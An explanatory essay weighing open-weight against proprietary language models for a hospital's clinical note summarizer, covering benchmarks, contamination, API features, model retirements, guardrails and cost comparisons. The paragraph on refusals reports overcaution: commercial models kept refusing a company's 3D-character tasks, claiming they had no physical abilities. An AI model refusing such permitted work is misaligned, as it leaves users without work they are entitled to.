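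Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail proprietary ones by about 4.4 months, though it also says they have "caught up" on capability. The estimate uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete in half of its attempts. Proprietary models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. The task length for proprietary models doubles every 5.5 months, so growing by a factor of 1.74 takes them about 4.4 months. For open-weight models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

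I wouldn't plan around that date. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction and says the gap resets with every release cycle. An earlier forecast, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, has already failed. Dborin based it on the lag on an Artificial Analysis index, but on that day Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

Lambert expects open-weight models to keep chasing the leaders. His main argument, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), is that the work itself keeps changing. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise tasks that software can check, such as writing code that passes a test. Trailing companies can often buy the same practice tasks later at a steep discount, which helps them keep up in coding. But the leading companies are moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where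 the data is more private and progress is harder to measure. The leaders also have to stay ahead somewhere, or customers will switch to cheaper models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models won't keep up in every area.

Some of Mozilla's results fit that forecast. On a test of work in a computer terminal, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and the best proprietary model scored 88.8. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. That last gap hardly matters for summarizing a 5,000-token note, but it could be serious if the hospital wanted to search a patient's entire record.

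### From a benchmark score to a shortlist

Huyen uses public scores only to draw up a shortlist, partly because they may not measure the right thing. She points out that neither of two well-known leaderboards she compared, from Hugging Face and Stanford, tested summarization. Stanford's included medical exam questions, but a model could answer those well and still leave a drug allergy out of a summary.

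She also thinks public benchmarks are probably contaminated, so a model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data. Rylan Schaeffer, a Stanford student, demonstrated this in a satirical 2023 paper by training a tiny model only on benchmark data. The model got near-perfect scores and beat far larger models. Most contamination is accidental, because developers collect training text from the internet, which includes the benchmarks. Some is deliberate but well meant, because training on good test questions can make a model better for its users.

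One check for contamination is to look for sequences of, say, 13 tokens that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. The hospital could do that only for a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. The check would also miss a developer who trained on new tasks closely resembling the test, which Lambert says is common practice. Contamination also affects proprietary models, so it distorts the gap only if one group benefits more. Epoch's finding about private benchmarks suggests that open-weight models benefit more. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even where Kimi K3 scored higher on their benchmarks.

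The hospital could sensibly shortlist the best open-weight model its lawyers accept, a smaller one that fits its existing hardware, and a leading proprietary model as a reference. If real notes can't leave the network, clinicians could write fictional notes to compare all three, then test the two open-weight models on real notes in-house. They should check whether the note supports every statement in the summary, and whether the summary leaves out anything a doctor would need.

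If an open-weight model reaches the score the hospital set in advance, the hospital has no reason to reject it for trailing by three months on a public index. If none does, the hospital could wait a few months for the next release and rerun the same test, or check whether its privacy rule allows a proprietary model.

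## Comparing features, control and cost

If an open-weight model and a proprietary one both pass the clinicians' test, the hospital still has to compare their features, who can change or withdraw each model, and what each would cost at the hospital's volume of use.

### What API providers supply

In the O'Reilly chapter, Huyen lists four things an application often needs around the model. The service has to scale to stay fast and affordable as traffic grows. Function calling lets the model use outside tools, for instance to look up a patient's latest blood test. Structured outputs follow a fixed format, such as JSON, that other software can read. Guardrails reduce the risk of harmful responses, such as racist ones. All this takes time to build, so many companies pay an API provider that already has it.

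Huyen's table lists self-hosted models as having little or no support for function calling and structured outputs, which is out of date. vLLM, a free and widely used program for running open-weight models, supports both, returns logprobs and accepts requests in OpenAI's format. During setup, the team still has to choose the parser that matches its model, because function-call formats differ between models.

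Keeping the service running is still hard. In a May 2026 survey by SlashData and Mozilla, 51% of developers who used open-weight models had them in production, compared with 63% for proprietary models. The difference was almost entirely in larger organisations. Small businesses reported 53% for open-weight models and 54% for proprietary ones, while large enterprises reported 57% and 73%. Mozilla reports that developers named maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling (23%) as obstacles more often than poor model performance (17%).

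The survey is only indirect evidence about self-hosting, because it compares kinds of model rather than kinds of hosting, and some developers may have picked open-weight models for experiments they never meant to launch. But it is consistent with the software, which suggests that a hospital can now get the individual features for free but still needs people to operate them.

### What API providers withhold

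Suppose the hospital also wants the model to mark each note "urgent" or "routine". Logprobs would show whether the model gave "urgent" a probability of 98% or 51%, which the label alone doesn't show, so the hospital could send the close calls to a nurse. It would first have to check on its own notes that labels with lower probabilities are wrong more often.

Huyen considers logprobs very useful for classification, evaluation and interpretability. Many APIs return few or none. She suspects providers fear that competitors would use them to copy the model. The hospital could do without logprobs for plain summaries.

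Providers also decide whether customers may finetune a proprietary model, and which kinds of finetuning they can use. OpenAI is closing its self-serve finetuning. According to its list of retirements, organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Models they have already finetuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model. It will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so teams that finetuned that model will lose their versions eight days after the cutoff for new training jobs.

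### Who supplies the guardrails

Self-hosting reduces the hospital's need to screen outgoing data but requires the hospital to supply every guardrail itself. Huyen described this trade-off in her 2024 post.

Some guardrails are simple, such as software that detects an empty answer or broken JSON and sends the query again, but a retry doubles the number of calls and roughly doubles the wait. Sending the query twice at the same time and keeping the better answer avoids the extra wait but still doubles the cost. Other guardrails conflict with the way an application displays text. If the doctor sees the summary word by word as the model writes it, a bad sentence may appear before any filter has checked it.

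The trade-off is smaller for the hospital than it sounds, because a provider's filters screen for things like hate speech, while the worst likely failure here is a wrong dose or a missing allergy. Either way, the hospital has to build a check of each summary against the note it summarizes.

### Limits, refusals and changes to the model

API customers have to stay within the provider's rate limits. The hospital's average of 278,000 tokens a minute at full scale is a poor guide to its busiest hour, so the hospital should have the provider confirm a limit for that hour in writing before launch. API reliability also varies. In *Common pitfalls when building generative AI applications*, Huyen reports that one team told her 10% of its API calls timed out.

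Providers also train models to refuse some requests, to protect users and avoid lawsuits, and Huyen thinks proprietary models are more likely to refuse too much. She gives the example of Convai, a company she advises that builds 3D characters that can pick up objects in a virtual world. The commercial models it tried kept replying that, as AI models, they had no physical abilities, and Convai eventually finetuned open-weight models instead. Huyen doesn't say how far Convai got with better prompts, so the case doesn't show that finetuning was necessary. The hospital should include notes about overdoses and assaults in its tests, since a model might refuse to process them.

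A provider can also change a model without announcing it, which may break existing prompts. Huyen concluded that such changes made commercial models unusable in strictly regulated applications, though she hoped providers would become more open as the industry matured.

OpenAI, at least, has become more predictable. Customers can request a dated version of a model, such as the GPT-5 of 7 August 2025, and OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. Preview models may get only two weeks. But on 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and the page that states its notice policy gives no reason for the shorter period.

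### Losing a model

GPT-5 shuts down in OpenAI's API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. A hospital that built its summarizer on GPT-5 had half a year to test a replacement, rewrite its prompts and have clinicians check the results. That is manageable, but the hospital would have to repeat the work for the next model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running longer.

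Customers of Claude Fable 5 had no such notice. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Its other models kept working. Anthropic restored Fable 5 about three weeks later, on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A summarizer that depended on Fable 5 alone would have been down until then.

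Huyen also mentions providers that go out of business or stop serving a country, and countries that ban a provider, as Italy briefly did with OpenAI in 2023.

Nobody can switch off weights that the hospital has downloaded, although a government could forbid their use. The hospital can keep the same weights for as long as it likes, which is the strongest argument for open weights where every change needs a new clinical review. But the hospital has to maintain the service around the model, and the model keeps its old mistakes while newer models improve.

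### Why the two kinds of cost behave differently

An API provider charges for each token, and the price usually stays the same as usage grows. For a company that owns its own cluster, most of the cost is fixed. In Huyen's example, a cluster that can serve 1 billion tokens a day has the same computing cost whether it serves 1 million tokens or 1 billion, apart from some electricity, so each token costs about a thousand times as much at the lower volume.

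If self-hosting costs F per day and an API charges p per million tokens, the two cost the same at F/p million tokens per day. Above that volume, self-hosting is cheaper, provided the cluster can serve that many tokens.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital pays $3,000 a day for a cluster the size of the one in Huyen's example, including the cost of engineers. A proprietary API costs $10 per million tokens, and another firm's API for an open-weight model costs $0.50 per million.

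| Invented daily costs | Self-hosted | Proprietary API | Open-weight model, another firm's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 10 million tokens | $3,000 | $100 | $5 |
| Full scale, 400 million tokens | $3,000 | $4,000 | $200 |
| Self-hosting becomes cheaper above | – | 300 million tokens | 6 billion tokens |

At full scale, self-hosting saves the hospital $1,000 a day compared with the proprietary API, but that comparison changes both the model and the host. If the hospital is willing to use an open-weight model, it can save $3,800 a day by calling one through an API, without running any machines. Self-hosting can't match the open-weight API's price at any volume. Even at full capacity, the cluster would cost $3 per million tokens, and it would have to serve six times that volume to break even with the API.

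If the privacy rules exclude both APIs, the break-even volume no longer matters, and the hospital has to decide whether the summaries are worth the cost of self-hosting or a vendor's private installation. Self-hosting costs $1.50 a note in the pilot and just under 4 cents at full scale. Compared with using the open-weight API, the rules add $2,800 a day at full scale, or about $1 million a year, which would be useful for whoever wrote them to know.

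### Checking the invented figures against real prices

The result depends heavily on the API price. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, puts Claude Fable 5 at roughly $10 per million tokens in August, twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. At $5, the hospital's full-scale bill falls to $2,000 and break-even rises to 600 million tokens, so self-hosting costs more than even a leading proprietary model. Both developers have since released newer models, so the hospital should redo the calculation with current prices.

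Prices can be far lower. Zhipu announced prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. If each summary has 400 tokens, the hospital would pay about $76 a day at full scale, though a host it trusts with patient records might charge more.

Prices can also rise. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open-weight model's list price. If the hypothetical 50-cent price rose to 4.6 times its level, or $2.30, break-even would be 1.3 billion tokens, still more than the cluster can serve.

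Some bills are lower than list prices suggest. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, notes that input tokens typically cost about a fifth as much as output tokens, and that batch APIs, which return answers later, charge about half the standard price. Summarizing uses far more input than output, so most of its tokens are billed at the lower rate. The hospital could also prepare summaries overnight, at the batch price, for patients due the next morning.

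In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculated how long purchased hardware takes to pay for itself. Small models on a $2,000 graphics card broke even within about three months. Kimi K2, on sixteen processors costing $240,000, took 8.7 months to break even against Claude 4 Opus and 69.3 months against GPT-5, which will itself have lasted only sixteen months.

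For a hospital, those figures are too favourable to self-hosting. Pan and colleagues leave out staffing and maintenance, and they assume the machines run at full capacity throughout working hours. Their formula also counts two output tokens for every input token, although they describe the ratio as the reverse. With 5,000 tokens in and 400 out, GPT-5 would cost about $1.90 per million tokens, while their formula gives $7.08. The payback period wouldn't lengthen by the same factor, because the hospital's own machines would also process input faster than output.

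Hosting a model requires engineers to speed it up, scale the service and maintain it, and Huyen warns that this can cost more than using an API. She adds that the biggest companies are probably not the ones hit hardest by API bills, because they can negotiate discounts.

### A mostly idle cluster

Patil, an engineer at the insurance company GEICO, measured the cost of idle time in research he did independently of his employer. He ran three open-weight models on rented H100 processors, sent between 1 and 200 requests a second, and divided the rental price by the number of output tokens. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a million output tokens cost about $7.60 at one request a second and $0.21 at full load, a 36-fold difference on the same processor.

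In *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, Patil's rule is that a cost estimate which ignores utilization has to be divided by utilization. If a processor runs at 25% of its capacity, each token costs four times the estimate. The hospital's hypothetical cluster would run at 40% of capacity at full scale, which raises the cost per million tokens from $3 to $7.50. In the pilot it would run at 1%, and a million tokens would cost $300.

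The full-scale hospital would send 80,000 requests a day, an average of slightly under one a second, which is the lightest and most expensive load Patil tested. His requests had only 512 input tokens each, about a tenth as many as a clinical note, so the hospital's would keep a processor busier. Still, 80,000 notes a day isn't enough work to keep a cluster fully busy.

Running the machines at full capacity isn't practical either, because doctors are waiting for the responses. At the cheapest load for Llama 3.1 8B, the slowest 1% of requests took more than seven seconds to produce a first token. When Patil required nearly all requests to produce the first token within 300 milliseconds and each later one within 50 milliseconds, the lowest cost rose by 13% to 91%, depending on the model and its precision.

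The hospital could rent one processor by the hour for the pilot, share a cluster with other applications, or give the hardware overnight work. These measures reduce the cost of idle time, but the hospital still has to pay the engineers on quiet days.

### Is customisation still a reason to self-host?

Huyen's chapter presents the freedom to finetune as an advantage of open weights. On the Super Data Science Podcast, however, she called finetuning "the last line of defense" and said she had given it up. She said that training is now fairly easy, but that the team then has to deploy the finetuned model, make it run efficiently and check whether it still keeps up with each new base model. She now spends the time on tools and web search.

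Her host, Jon Krohn, had a similar experience. His start-up finetuned a small Llama model because getting the same result from GPT-4 took many calls. About six months later, a newer OpenAI model could do the whole task.

Some companies have instead switched from proprietary to open-weight models. Nolan reports that the legal software company Harvey, which used to customise proprietary models, trained its new model on top of Kimi K3. Harvey says the new model beats K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters built a model from Alibaba's Qwen for document review that it previously ran on Claude. Both companies have large collections of specialist text and a narrow task they perform constantly, so they can spread the cost of retraining over a lot of work.

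Huyen's change of mind therefore weakens the case more for most builders than for companies like these. The hospital should try better prompts first, and consider finetuning if clinicians keep finding the same kind of error. OpenAI's withdrawal also makes open weights a safer basis for a team that does need to finetune. But the need to customise a model gives the team little reason to self-host, because it can pay a service to finetune and run an open-weight model.

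### Sending simple work to smaller models

In the interview, Huyen advised teams worried about token costs to find out which queries use the most tokens and move the easy ones to smaller models. Her 2024 post describes doing this with a router, often a small classifier, that predicts what the user wants and picks a model or avoids using one. A request to reset a password, for example, only needs a link.

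Companies seem to be matching models to tasks instead of sending everything to the most expensive one, as Gillin (2026) found in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes an app-building platform, compared the old habit to "chartering a jet to cross the street". Spending data cited by Nolan is consistent with this shift, with Fable 5 making up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic.

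Suppose 80% of the hospital's notes are routine and go to the 50-cent model, while the rest go to the $10 one. The daily bill at full scale falls from $4,000 to $960, or $2.40 per million tokens on average. To break even, the $3,000 cluster would have to process 1.25 billion tokens a day instead of 300 million, which is more than it can handle. A self-hosting team can use smaller models too, but it saves money only if it gives up some machines or fills them with other work.

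The hospital would have to decide carefully which notes count as routine. A short note can contain an important detail, so the type of visit may be a safer criterion than length.

### Using a standard API

Whichever model a team chooses, Huyen wants it to follow a standard API, such as the widely copied OpenAI format, so the team can replace it easily. Her 2024 post also describes a gateway, a layer of software through which all the hospital's applications would reach every model, self-hosted or not. If a provider changes its API, the team only has to update the gateway. The gateway can also send requests to a second model when the first is unavailable, which would have kept a summarizer running in June 2026.

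Two models that share a format can still behave differently. Given the same prompt, one may write a longer summary or omit a different detail, so the hospital should test its second model before needing to use it.

The standard format also covers only the basic exchange of requests and answers. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts, its tool for building agents and its evaluation dashboard. A hospital that kept its prompts and tests with OpenAI would have to move them even if it never changed models. It should keep both in its own code, where it can run them on any model it is considering.
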